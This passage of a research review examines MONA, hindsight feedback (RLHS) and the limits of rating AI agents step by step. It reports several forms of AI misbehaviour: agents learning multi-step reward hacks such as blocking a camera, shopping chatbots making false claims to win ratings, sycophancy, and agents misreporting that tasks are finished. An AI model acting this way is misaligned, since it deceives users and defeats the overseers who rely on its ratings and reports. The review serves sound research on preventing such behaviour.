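- Noise hardly affected the horizon at which hacking began, since that depends on how many moves it takes for blocking the camera to pay off.

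Noise therefore narrowed the range of good horizons but didn't eliminate it. Lindner put the range at about 5 to 15 steps. In a modified version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A developer outside a toy world won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to guess low.

Very noisy approval was worse for safety than no approval. An agent with no approval was better at avoiding the hack, though it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

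MONA also removed a hack the agent had already learned. When the team started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA replaced that behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. In this case, it did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

Lindner acknowledged that random noise is an easy test. A hack usually takes several unusual moves in a row, and random errors are unlikely to favour all of them. But human errors often have a common cause. A rater who, for some irrelevant reason, liked to see boxes in front of the camera would reward the first step of the hack every time. The experiment doesn't show how large a systematic error MONA can tolerate, or how often human raters make such errors.

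A shorter horizon isn't always safer or less capable either. Take two paths with three rewards each:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead, or all three, takes the upper path. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. An agent could find a reward hack by accident in the same way, if the first steps of the hack happened to look good. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks. They think finding one by accident is much less likely, and less dangerous, than finding one through training that searches for it.

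### An overseer that has to learn

The accurate approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that could already do the task properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

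| Training in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data that the original team had released, so they confirm what the team reported but don't replicate it. The last row comes from Heath's own pilot runs, which lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Heath also ran most settings only once, so chance could have strongly affected the results.

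The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent mostly failed at the task. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance of learning to block a camera first. Heath makes this point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent. With longer training, the agent might have become competent or started to hack.

Another problem with this type of learned approval is that one of the classifiers learned from examples of hacking, which somebody had to recognise first. MONA is for cases where nobody can recognise hacking. A test closer to those cases would train the approval only on what an overseer believes to be good progress, and then check whether hacking appears. Heath proposes longer runs and tests of approval based on simulated outcomes, which the pilots did not cover.

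The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a way to address deception in AI agents, but adds no new experiment. Lindner told Filan in a 2025 interview that the team had hoped for a realistic demonstration but had not managed one, partly because training language models over many steps was still difficult when they began. Lindner thought it would already be much easier by the time of the interview.

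### Hacks that fit in one step, and plans nobody approves

MONA does not protect against reward hacking within a single step. For example, a chatbot can earn a high rating with one flattering reply. In the programming environment, an agent could write good tests and then write code that just listed the expected answer to each one. This code would pass every test without solving the problem. The team discouraged this with a penalty for long programs, which worked because they knew about the trick.

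Letting an agent explain its step before the overseer rates it has a similar drawback. The explanation may help the overseer see why an unusual step is good, but it also gives the agent another way to persuade the overseer within that step.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten and can't move as far into unfamiliar territory. This argument only holds if the steps are small enough. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Lindner gives the example of letting an agent work on a research task for an hour and then rating its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. If an hour is long enough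 for the agent to do serious damage, MONA's restriction on later rewards doesn't help.

MONA's second drawback is that it will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, which maximises the total. If the measure is flawed, an agent with a lower score can still do better work. In the programming environment, the MONA agents earned less reward on their own tests but solved more of the problems when the team checked their solutions against separate, high-quality tests. A lower score does mean worse work when the measure is sound. An agent that learns only from approval is unlikely to discover a brilliant step that looks wrong to its overseer, such as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts in 2016.

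Liang and colleagues propose showing raters simulated consequences, which would recover some of that lost performance. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep consequences out of the ratings and tackle single-step hacks by other means. They thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025, and recommended MONA only for developers who can't accept even a low rate of hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Using an imperfect monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training can make matters worse, because it favours whichever bad behaviour the monitor misses. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

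## The case for showing raters the consequences

A rater who never sees the consequences of a step has to imagine them, and the step itself can influence what the rater imagines. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, base their case for simulated consequences on this weakness. Their argument goes:

1. The value of advice depends on what people do after hearing it and how that turns out.
2. A rater who scores the advice immediately has to forecast this.
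3. The forecast relies partly on what the AI said.
4. An AI can therefore raise its rating by making the future look better, without making it any better.
5. Training on immediate ratings rewards the AI for doing so.

The argument applies only to forecasting errors that the AI can cause. If a rater is pessimistic about everything, the AI gains nothing from that pessimism.

The third premise fails if the rater can easily check what the AI said, but many users can't or don't check, and they may not want to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people preferred and trusted AI models that validated them, even though the validation could worsen their judgment.

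### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let *s* be the state of the world after a conversation, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution. Let *z* be the user's state of mind, which determines what they do next, and let *U*(*s*, *z*) be how well things then turn out for them on average. Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing the conversation:

foresight value = E[*U*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs

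hindsight value = E[*U*(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from a simulator's beliefs

In both definitions, what the AI said affects *z* and therefore the user's decision. It also affects the facts used to judge that decision, but only in the foresight value.

Suppose a customer gains 1 from buying a television with 8K resolution, loses 1 from buying one without it, and gets 0 from leaving the shop without buying one. The product data don't include the resolution, and the simulator estimates a 20% chance that the television has 8K.

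| What the chatbot says | Customer's belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The resolution isn't listed" | 20% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| "It has 8K" | 95% | Buys | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

Training on foresight value rewards the lie, and training on hindsight value punishes it.

This requires the simulator's beliefs about the world to be independent of what the AI told the user. If the simulator read the conversation and believed the claim about 8K, the AI would again be rewarded for lying. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They argue that the simulator then doesn't have to be accurate, and can even be the AI's own model, because the AI has no incentive to distort beliefs that its words can't affect.

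Even an independent simulator can lead training to reward a lie if its estimate is wrong enough. If the simulator wrongly put the chance of 8K at 40%, buying would still be worth −0.2, and training would not reward the lie. At 70%, buying would be worth 0.4, and training would reward it. The AI can't change the simulator's mistake, but it can learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates.

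*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this problem in general, calling a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the opposite is true in reality. It proves that, apart from trivial cases, such reversals are essentially unavoidable when training can choose from a large enough set of policies. It also derives a limited planning horizon within which a looser safety standard holds.

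Liang and colleagues have a theorem that favours looking further ahead. If raters see *N* steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount applied to each later step, and *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 with no consequences shown, about 3.1 with ten steps and about 0.05 with fifty. But it counts only what the rater doesn't see, and assumes that the steps shown are accurate. A longer simulation leaves less out and gives the simulator's mistakes more room to matter.

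### Chatbots that advise shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that helped people choose products, restaurants or online courses. The customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, but the customer, who had one essential requirement, had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

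With immediate feedback, the rater compared two conversations as soon as they ended. With simulated hindsight, the rater first learned whether the item the customer bought met the requirement. *True utility* was −1 if the item didn't meet the requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. Online training scores new answers as the model produces them, while offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons.

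| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, online | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight, online | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight from the chatbot's own model, online | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Immediate feedback, offline | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Simulated hindsight, offline | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. Hindsight feedback reversed the fall, though a utility of 0.18 is only a little better than buying nothing. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern.

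These results don't show whether the improvement required a simulation. The raters who gave immediate feedback couldn't see the product details. A rater with access to those details could have caught a false claim about 8K without seeing any consequences, and Liang and colleagues don't report a comparison with such raters.

Hindsight also exposes only the errors that show up in the simulated consequences. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the simulation showed no problem. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hindsight might still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices.

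### Two hundred people in a mock shop

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the shopping chatbots. Ten people tested each of two versions of Llama-3-8B in each of ten scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the item or return it, and Liang and colleagues used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

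| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the best evidence for the opposing view. People rated the two chatbots almost identically until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate ratings barely indicated which one had served them better.

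The study was an easy test of hindsight, however. The researchers assigned the requirements, the chatbots gave pre-generated answers, and buyers learned a fact rather than a simulated future that might be wrong. Hardly anything depended on luck, so outcome bias could do little harm.

Both chatbots had also learned from simulated raters. In a separate check on ten training scenarios, the simulated rater's preference matched the majority of 30 people every time, and its purchases matched those of people 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and the match may not hold in longer conversations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites other research in which simulated users were more cooperative than real ones.

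### Hindsight ratings for agents

Recent experiments apply hindsight to agents that take many steps, mostly using recorded consequences instead of simulated ones. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* trained a small model on the usual outcome reward plus a fixed AI grader's score for each action. The tasks were text-based household chores (ALFWorld) and shopping in a simulated online store (WebShop). The grader saw either the run up to that action or the whole run, with the success label hidden, and answered one of two questions.

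| Question to the grader | What the grader saw | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Did this action help? | Run so far | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Did this action help? | Whole run | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Will the task succeed? | Run so far | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Will the task succeed? | Whole run | 69.3% | 68.3% |

Seeing the whole run helped when the grader judged how much each action contributed. When the grader was asked about success instead, seeing the whole run made the ALFWorld results worse than using no step scores at all. This is probably because every action in a finished run shares the same outcome, so the scores do little to identify which actions mattered.

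Seeing a step's immediate result but not the rest of the run can mislead a grader. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but first put it there cold. The grader gave this premature step 0.79 when it saw only the run so far, 0.90 when it also saw the immediate result, and 0.60 when it saw the whole run.

Hindsight also doesn't correct a grader's fixed biases. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own actions after seeing the whole run. The models overrated checking which items they were carrying, approving it 81% of the time. When an agent was trained on uncalibrated self-ratings, this nearly useless check made up 24% of its actions. To correct this, the team added a reward for self-ratings that matched the real task score. Llama-3-8B's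 average success on the validation tasks was 28.2% with task rewards alone, 32.8% with uncalibrated self-ratings and 36.5% with the correction. Farquhar and colleagues would object to this correction because it ties the ratings more closely to outcomes.

These experiments show that hindsight can make step ratings more useful. They provide little evidence about safety, because the tasks gave agents few ways to tamper with the evaluation of the result.

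### What the two sides disagree about

Farquhar and colleagues classify the problem Liang and colleagues address as single-step reward hacking. They would tackle it through scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they would struggle to judge alone. They object that hindsight invites multi-step hacks.

Both sides can be right, because an AI can get an undeserved rating in two ways. It can send a message that gives the rater false beliefs, or it can use a multi-step hack that raises the rating through later events. Hiding later events from the rater protects against the hack but not the misleading message, and showing them does the reverse. The shopping chatbots had no later step in which to benefit from a hack, so those experiments couldn't have revealed the danger that worries Farquhar and colleagues.

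Farquhar and colleagues' main evidence is the loan experiment, where hacking returned once a frozen model's decisions determined the approval. Like the simulated customer, that model read the AI's text and acted on it. The important difference is what counted as a good result. The loan reward favoured decisions based on nationality, while the shopping raters learned whether customers got the feature they had asked for. The loan experiment therefore shows the danger of calculating approval from a flawed reward, but not what happens when a rater watches a simulated future and can object to how the result came about.

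A simulator rules out some of the tricks that real consequences would reward, but it can also reward tricks that work only in simulation, so it matters who runs it. Liang and colleagues need the simulator to be independent of the AI's message, which a developer can arrange by controlling the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues worry about a subtler dependence, in which the agent learns over many rounds what a fixed simulator responds to. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes this problem with simulated users. Agents trained against a very predictable one earned higher training rewards, but their real competence declined as they adapted to its quirks. Agents trained against a more varied one held up better when a different model played the user.

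### Combining the two

One compromise is to train each step only on its own rating, as MONA does, but show the rater a simulation in which people, rather than the agent, continue from that step. The rater would watch what happens instead of receiving a score, and could reject a good result reached by bad means. This is only a partial solution, because the agent could still learn to nudge the simulated people, as it nudged the frozen model in the loan task.

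A more cautious compromise shows the rater only the immediate result of a step. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores a recorded action after revealing the next observation, such as that the agent has picked up the apple. MONA's safety theorem already allows approval to depend on the situation an action produces. But seeing the immediate result can still make a bad step look better, as in the cold mug example.

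Deciding between the two sides would take an environment that offers both kinds of hack. Suppose an agent shops for a customer in two steps. It first turns the customer's request into a checklist, then recommends a product and explains why. A false claim about the product is a single-step hack. Leaving the hardest requirement off the checklist, so that almost any product passes, is a multi-step one. The developers would train each step only on its own rating, and measure success by a hidden test of whether the product met the original request. The two arguments imply these predictions:

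| What the rater sees | False claims | Weakened checklists |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's text | Likely | Unlikely |
| The agent's text and the product data | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A simulated purchase, checked against the checklist | Unlikely | Likely |
| A simulated purchase and the customer's later use of the product | Unlikely | Disputed |

The two sides predict different results in the last row. If weakened checklists appeared there too, Farquhar and colleagues would be right that even rich simulated consequences bring back multi-step hacking. If none appeared, the objection would apply mainly to simulations that report a flawed score. If raters with the product data did just as well, the simulation would be unnecessary for a task like this. The last two conditions could be repeated with a frozen copy of the agent taking the second step in the simulation, and then with the agent itself,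 to show how much the results depend on who takes that step.

The agents would also have to be good at the task. Otherwise, a low rate of hacking would mean as little as it did in Heath's pilot runs. Heath's version of Camera Dropbox already lets researchers swap one kind of approval for another, but its agent doesn't send the rater messages, so researchers could use it to test only the multi-step half of the dispute. Filan proposed a separate test of how much ability is lost by using foresight ratings. Researchers would train a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and see how far it surpasses that player.

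## Why long tasks are hard to judge one step at a time

The loan decisions and shop conversations in the experiments above were short enough for a rater to read everything the AI did. Step ratings are more useful to developers in tasks that take hours or days, where a final pass or fail can hide a lot of progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 computer tasks. On 30 of the tasks, the average score was 0.22 when only complete success counted and 0.65 with credit for partial progress. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that as tasks get longer, researchers turn from final results to ratings of individual steps, both to train and to test agents.

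Byrnes argues that an auditor is least able to rate individual steps in long tasks, because the auditor has not done the project and cannot see what information the AI has and lacks.

### An auditor who has not done the project

Suppose a company gives an AI agent two days to find out why its billing program charges some customers twice, and to fix it. On the first day, the agent discovers that every double charge went to a customer in Brazil, within an hour of midnight. On the second morning, it proposes to look up when Brazil abolished daylight saving time. This is a good step given the earlier discovery, but most auditors who saw only this proposal would think it a distraction.

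Byrnes's own example is an AI that is designing an aircraft and wants to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. (Tempering means reheating hardened steel to make it less brittle.) The question could be vital or pointless. To know which, the auditor would need to understand the design so far, along with a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy. Spelled out, the objection is:

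1. Whether a step helps often depends on what the AI has learned while doing the project.
2. An auditor who arrives to rate one step has not learned it.
3. Catching up can take as much work as redoing the project to that point.
4. Under the audit protocol, the AI gains only from steps that look good to the auditor.
5. So unless audits become very expensive, training won't teach the AI to choose steps whose merit depends on what it has learned.

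The first premise applies more to progress than to validity or permission. For example, an auditor who knows nothing about Brazil can still tell that the agent is not allowed to open customers' bank details.

The third premise is true of only some steps. The auditor could learn what matters about the daylight saving query from one sentence and confirm it in minutes by checking the billing records. Other choices depend on knowledge that is harder to pass on, such as many small signs, noticed over a day, that one part of the program is badly written and another is sound.

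Even if an auditor has to redo the work to catch up, a developer can limit the effort by auditing only a few steps. Suppose a project has 200 equal steps, and auditing a step takes as much work as doing all the steps up to and including it. Auditing every step would take about 100 times as much work as the project. Auditing two steps at random would take, on average, about as much work as the project. The developer would do this extra work only during training, but would get just two ratings from it.

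### Picking one step out of a thousand

Byrnes concludes from the fourth premise that an auditor must be able to pick the bolt email out of 1,000 or even 1,000,000 similar proposals as the only one that advances the project, not just confirm that the email is reasonable.

The AI could also ask the supplier about the bolts' coating, thread or delivery date. If all these emails get the same score, training gives the AI no reason to ask the question that matters. A human employee who didn't care about the project would still care a little about what happens after sending an email, if only because they won't meet their boss until a week later. An AI that cared only about its next rating would not, so the auditor alone would have to distinguish the useful emails from the rest.

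A rater can be quite accurate and still fail to meet this demand. Let *g* be the share of proposals that are good, *t* the share of good ones that the rater approves, and *f* the share of bad ones that the rater approves. The share of approved steps that are good is then

*g* × *t* / (*g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × *f*)

Suppose a rater approves 95% of good steps and 5% of bad ones. If one of 1,000 proposed steps is good, the rater will approve on average 0.95 good steps and 49.95 bad ones, so about 1.9% of approvals are correct.

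| Good steps among the proposals | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

Which row applies depends on what the model tends to propose. There may be a thousand possible emails to a bolt supplier, but a model that has learned from much human engineering won't choose among them at random. If the auditor scores all the emails alike, training may leave the model's habits mostly unchanged. Byrnes is writing about AI that learns largely by trial and error and plans with its own model of the world, and warns that the argument might not apply to language models. But the more a developer trains a language model against step ratings, the less we can rely on its original habits to guide its choices.

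Training can also succeed when most approvals are wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method in which a model makes several attempts and learns from how each one's score compares with the group's average. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on

*J* = *t* − *f*

For the rater above, *J* is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The rater is 19 times as likely to approve a good step as a bad one, so good steps become more common, and the rater's errors only slow this down. Their experiments on programming tasks supported this. With random errors added to the scores, models improved when *J* was above zero and got worse when it was below.

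The good step does have to turn up among the attempts occasionally, and learning is slow when it rarely does. According to their equation, an AI would at first learn from this rater about 27,500 times more slowly if one step in a thousand were good than if half were. A perfect rater would make the slow case only about eight times faster. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found errors fairly harmless in coding tasks. Raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best average test score from 0.892 to 0.869, though this compares single runs.

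These results apply to random errors. If the rater instead approves the same 50 bad steps every time because they look right, training rewards them as much as the good step. A model that learns to satisfy the rater then has about one chance in 51 of settling on the good step, which is the same 2% as before. Byrnes's objection describes this second case, because the auditor confuses the bolt email with its rivals for lack of knowledge, and will still lack that knowledge at the next audit.

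Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring and reached a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that a model can learn to trigger may stall its progress or ruin it. Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent raters with the error rates above all approve a one-in-a-thousand step, they are right 87% of the time, compared with 27% for two raters. The review cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

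### A purchase that depends on what the AI doesn't know

Byrnes's other objection concerns steps that gather information. An AI working on lidar proposes to spend $225 on the American standard for the safe use of lasers, saying it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for a particular kind of pulse. The auditor can check the price and whether the document covers the question, but not whether the AI is really unsure.

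The value of buying the standard depends on how likely the AI's current answer is to be wrong. Suppose a wrong limit would lead to a $10,000 redesign, and the standard would give the correct one. If the AI's answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, buying the standard saves $4,000 on average. If the chance is 1%, it saves $100 and isn't worth the price. The AI could word its proposal to buy the standard the same way in both cases.

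Asking the AI how sure it is doesn't help much, because training rewards whichever explanation scores best, whether or not it is honest. Auditors can't reliably go by whether they would be uncertain themselves, because the AI may have worked out the answer earlier in the project, or may have missed something obvious to a person with years of experience and an hour to spend on this step. Byrnes concludes that auditors can only reward the kind of purchase that might help an AI in this position. An AI that learned from such ratings would not learn to look for the information it lacks.

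This is more convincing for a month of experiments than for a $225 document. A company could sensibly require the current safety standard for every laser product, however confident the designer is, and an auditor can apply that rule without knowing what the AI knew. For a more expensive step, a developer could ask several fresh copies of the AI the same question, giving them the same project notes but not mentioning the purchase. Widely different answers would support the claim of uncertainty, and matching answers would count against it, although the copies might all make the same mistake. Byrnes accepts that a reliable way to read a model's knowledge from its internal workings would answer the objection, but assumes that developers don't have one.

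### Two hundred judgments in a row

A rater with all the relevant knowledge will still make occasional mistakes, and a long task gives more opportunities for them. If a rater judges each of 200 steps correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging all of them correctly is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

To raise this to 95%, the rater could make only about one mistake in 3,900 steps.

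The 13% is the chance of a perfect record, not the chance that the project succeeds. A perfect record matters when a single wrong approval can do lasting damage, such as by letting the agent delete the only copy of the billing records. It also matters when later work builds on an unnoticed mistake. For example, if the agent wrongly blames the payment provider on the first morning, it may spend two days writing careful code around a problem that doesn't exist.

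Many mistakes are easier to undo. An agent making a restaurant reservation might click on the menu instead of the booking page, and an inattentive rater might approve the click. The agent can then go back, and the rater, who sees the history, is unlikely to approve the same click again. The table's figures are based on the assumption that later steps repair some share of the misjudged ones.

| Misjudged steps that later steps repair | Chance that 200 steps leave no lasting error |
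|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

Software agents get many chances to repair their mistakes, because a failing test can expose a faulty edit within minutes. But the agent has to be good at repairs, and the rater has to recognise a repair when it happens. Li and colleagues report that 12 of the 24 tasks no model solved involved finding and repairing faults in an existing analysis, and they concluded that sustained debugging was the main difficulty.

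Real errors are rarely independent either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined wrong approvals by the automatic tests for 250 programming tasks and found that repairing the tests for 18 of the tasks would remove about half of those approvals. If a rater's mistakes cluster in the same way, a perfect record is more common than the formula predicts. For example, a rater might misjudge 20 steps in one project out of ten and none in the other nine, and still be right 99% of the time. The tenth project would be in serious trouble, because a rater who has misunderstood it may also reject the repairs.

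### What the replies cost

Defenders of step ratings answer that judging a plan is easier than making one. The billing agent needed a day to notice the pattern in Brazil, and an auditor can confirm it in minutes. But this quick check shows only that the step is sensible, and Byrnes wants the auditor to see that it is better than other sensible steps. Auditors can get closer to that by comparing several proposals from the same point in the project, which requires the developer to run the AI's thinking several times. Steps that are good for reasons no human sees still get no credit.

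The easiest way to supply missing context is to have the agent explain its steps. Byrnes expects training to make these explanations more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever auditors can't check them. Agents' accounts of their own progress are already unreliable. Li and colleagues found that the fastest models often declared a task finished long before it was.

Auditors would depend less on explanations if they could search the project's records. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long coding tasks and look up earlier requirements, test results and tool outputs. With the same access, an auditor could check the billing records behind the claim about Brazil. Tool outputs are better evidence than the notes, because the agent writes the notes and could learn to tailor them to the auditor.

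More time and AI assistance would help with both of Byrnes's objections. Assistants can read two days of logs, and a developer could have one argue for a proposed step and another against it before a person decides. If the steps are small, this quickly takes a lot of computation. For example, a debate of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) about a 10-token action is a thousand times as long as the action. The assistants also have to be good judges, and the agent must not learn to mislead them.

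Finally, a partial forecast may be enough, because a rater who does somewhat better than chance could produce an agent that takes detours but still finishes the job. A company might accept the wasted work in a billing repair. This argument is much weaker if the rater makes the same mistake every time or the agent can do something irreversible.

### How large a step should be

Each of these difficulties changes with the amount of work that a rater judges at once. In the billing task, a step could be any of the following:

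| Step | What the auditor can judge | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open a log file | Whether the agent may open it | Why the agent chose this file |
| Find out whether the double charges share a time zone | Whether this is worth knowing, and whether the records support the answer | Detours on the way |
| Spend a day writing and testing a repair | Whether the repair looks sound | Whether the agent weakened a test or copied customer data |
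| Stop the double charges | Whether they stopped | How the agent stopped them |

The purpose of a very small step isn't evident, so the auditor has to guess it. A very large step lets the agent do a lot that the auditor will never see, and if a single step covers the whole task, process supervision becomes outcome supervision.

Larger steps require fewer judgments. If a developer groups the 200 steps into 10 blocks of 20, a rater needs only an 82% chance of judging each block correctly to have the same 13% chance of judging them all correctly. Whether a rater can be that accurate depends on whether each block ends in something the rater can examine, such as a test result or an answer with its evidence.

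Researchers have therefore tried to make steps match meaningful pieces of work. *HISR* (2026) treats a single turn as a unit that may be too small when a subgoal takes several turns. It uses a language model to divide agents' runs into segments, one for each subgoal, and rates those. This division relies on the finished run, which an auditor judging a step halfway through a task doesn't have yet. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) instead works forwards through long pieces of writing. The model writes several versions of the next segment from the same preceding text, and training compares their scores.

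Dividing a task into fixed time intervals makes little sense if the agent spends most of its time waiting. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that restocks a manufacturer's parts. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The obvious time to rate its work is just before it places the order, because the order commits the company's money. An hour-long audit during the two-day wait would not delay the order.

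### How developers divided long work in 2026

Prithvi Rajasekaran's *Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that builds whole applications. One agent, the planner, expanded a one-sentence request for a video game maker into 16 features and ten stages of work. A second built the features, and a third evaluated the result of each stage by clicking through the running program as a user would. The planner left out detailed technical instructions because a mistake in them could have spread to everything built afterwards.

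Before each stage, the building agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, then negotiated with the evaluator until they agreed. One stage alone had 27 criteria. Only this agreement required foresight, since the evaluator judged the work after it was done. The system replaced one distant outcome with ten nearer ones. This is possible when each piece of a project does something an evaluator can test, but a week spent choosing a research question has no such pieces. An evaluator that checks only the agreed criteria will also overlook whatever they leave out. Chen and colleagues warn of a similar problem when developers train and test agents with the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

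The full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. When Anthropic released a stronger model, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the building work. The new model worked coherently for over two hours on a music program, but the evaluator still found important gaps, including a record button that didn't record. The better agent made larger steps practical, which also left more work unchecked between evaluations.

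Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has run agents for much longer. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin reports that agents with equal status avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress. An auditor who approved every harmless-looking change could encourage the same habit, though this experiment did not involve training on step ratings. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the tasks, with a judge deciding after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents spent almost a week writing a web browser with over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) described the browser as buggy and incomplete.

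In another of Cursor's projects, agents spent more than three weeks rewriting part of the company's product, adding about 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The new version passed early automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. A reviewer would have to catch up on three weeks of the agents' decisions, much like Byrnes's auditor.

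## How accurately steps are judged in agent and research tasks

In 2026 several groups measured how often AI judges are right about the steps of tool-using agents and about decisions in research. Their figures range from below 50% to above 80% but are hard to compare. Some judges saw a finished run, while others saw only what was known when the decision had to be made. Some tests counted a judgment as right if experts agreed with it, and others only if it led to a better result.

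### Labelling every step of a finished run

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people give one of three labels to each of 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. The runs came from five models that each attempted the same 200 tasks, which ranged from questions that take several Wikipedia searches to customer-service conversations in which the agent has to follow a company's policy.

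| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and clearly advances the task | Reads a tool's output correctly; notices an earlier error and fixes it |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little effect | Opens a valid web address that returns an error; restates the plan |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | Invents evidence; breaks a policy; repeats a failed action unchanged |

The scale combines validity, progress and permission in one score, since a false statement and a broken rule both get −1 and only a step that helps gets +1. After an agent made an error, the raters also gave −1 to every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the error or moved to an unrelated part of the task.

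Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. They could see the whole run, the official solution and suggested labels from three AI models. They don't seem to have just copied the suggestions, because the final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time. When a separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without the suggestions, 84% of its labels matched the originals. So people can label agent steps fairly consistently when they have the answer and know how the run went, but the study doesn't show how consistent they would be halfway through a run.

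Fan and colleagues then gave 20 AI models the task and the complete run, and had them label every step. The table shows some of the results. A judge located the first error correctly if it picked the same step as the people did, or if both found no error.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with extended reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
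| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
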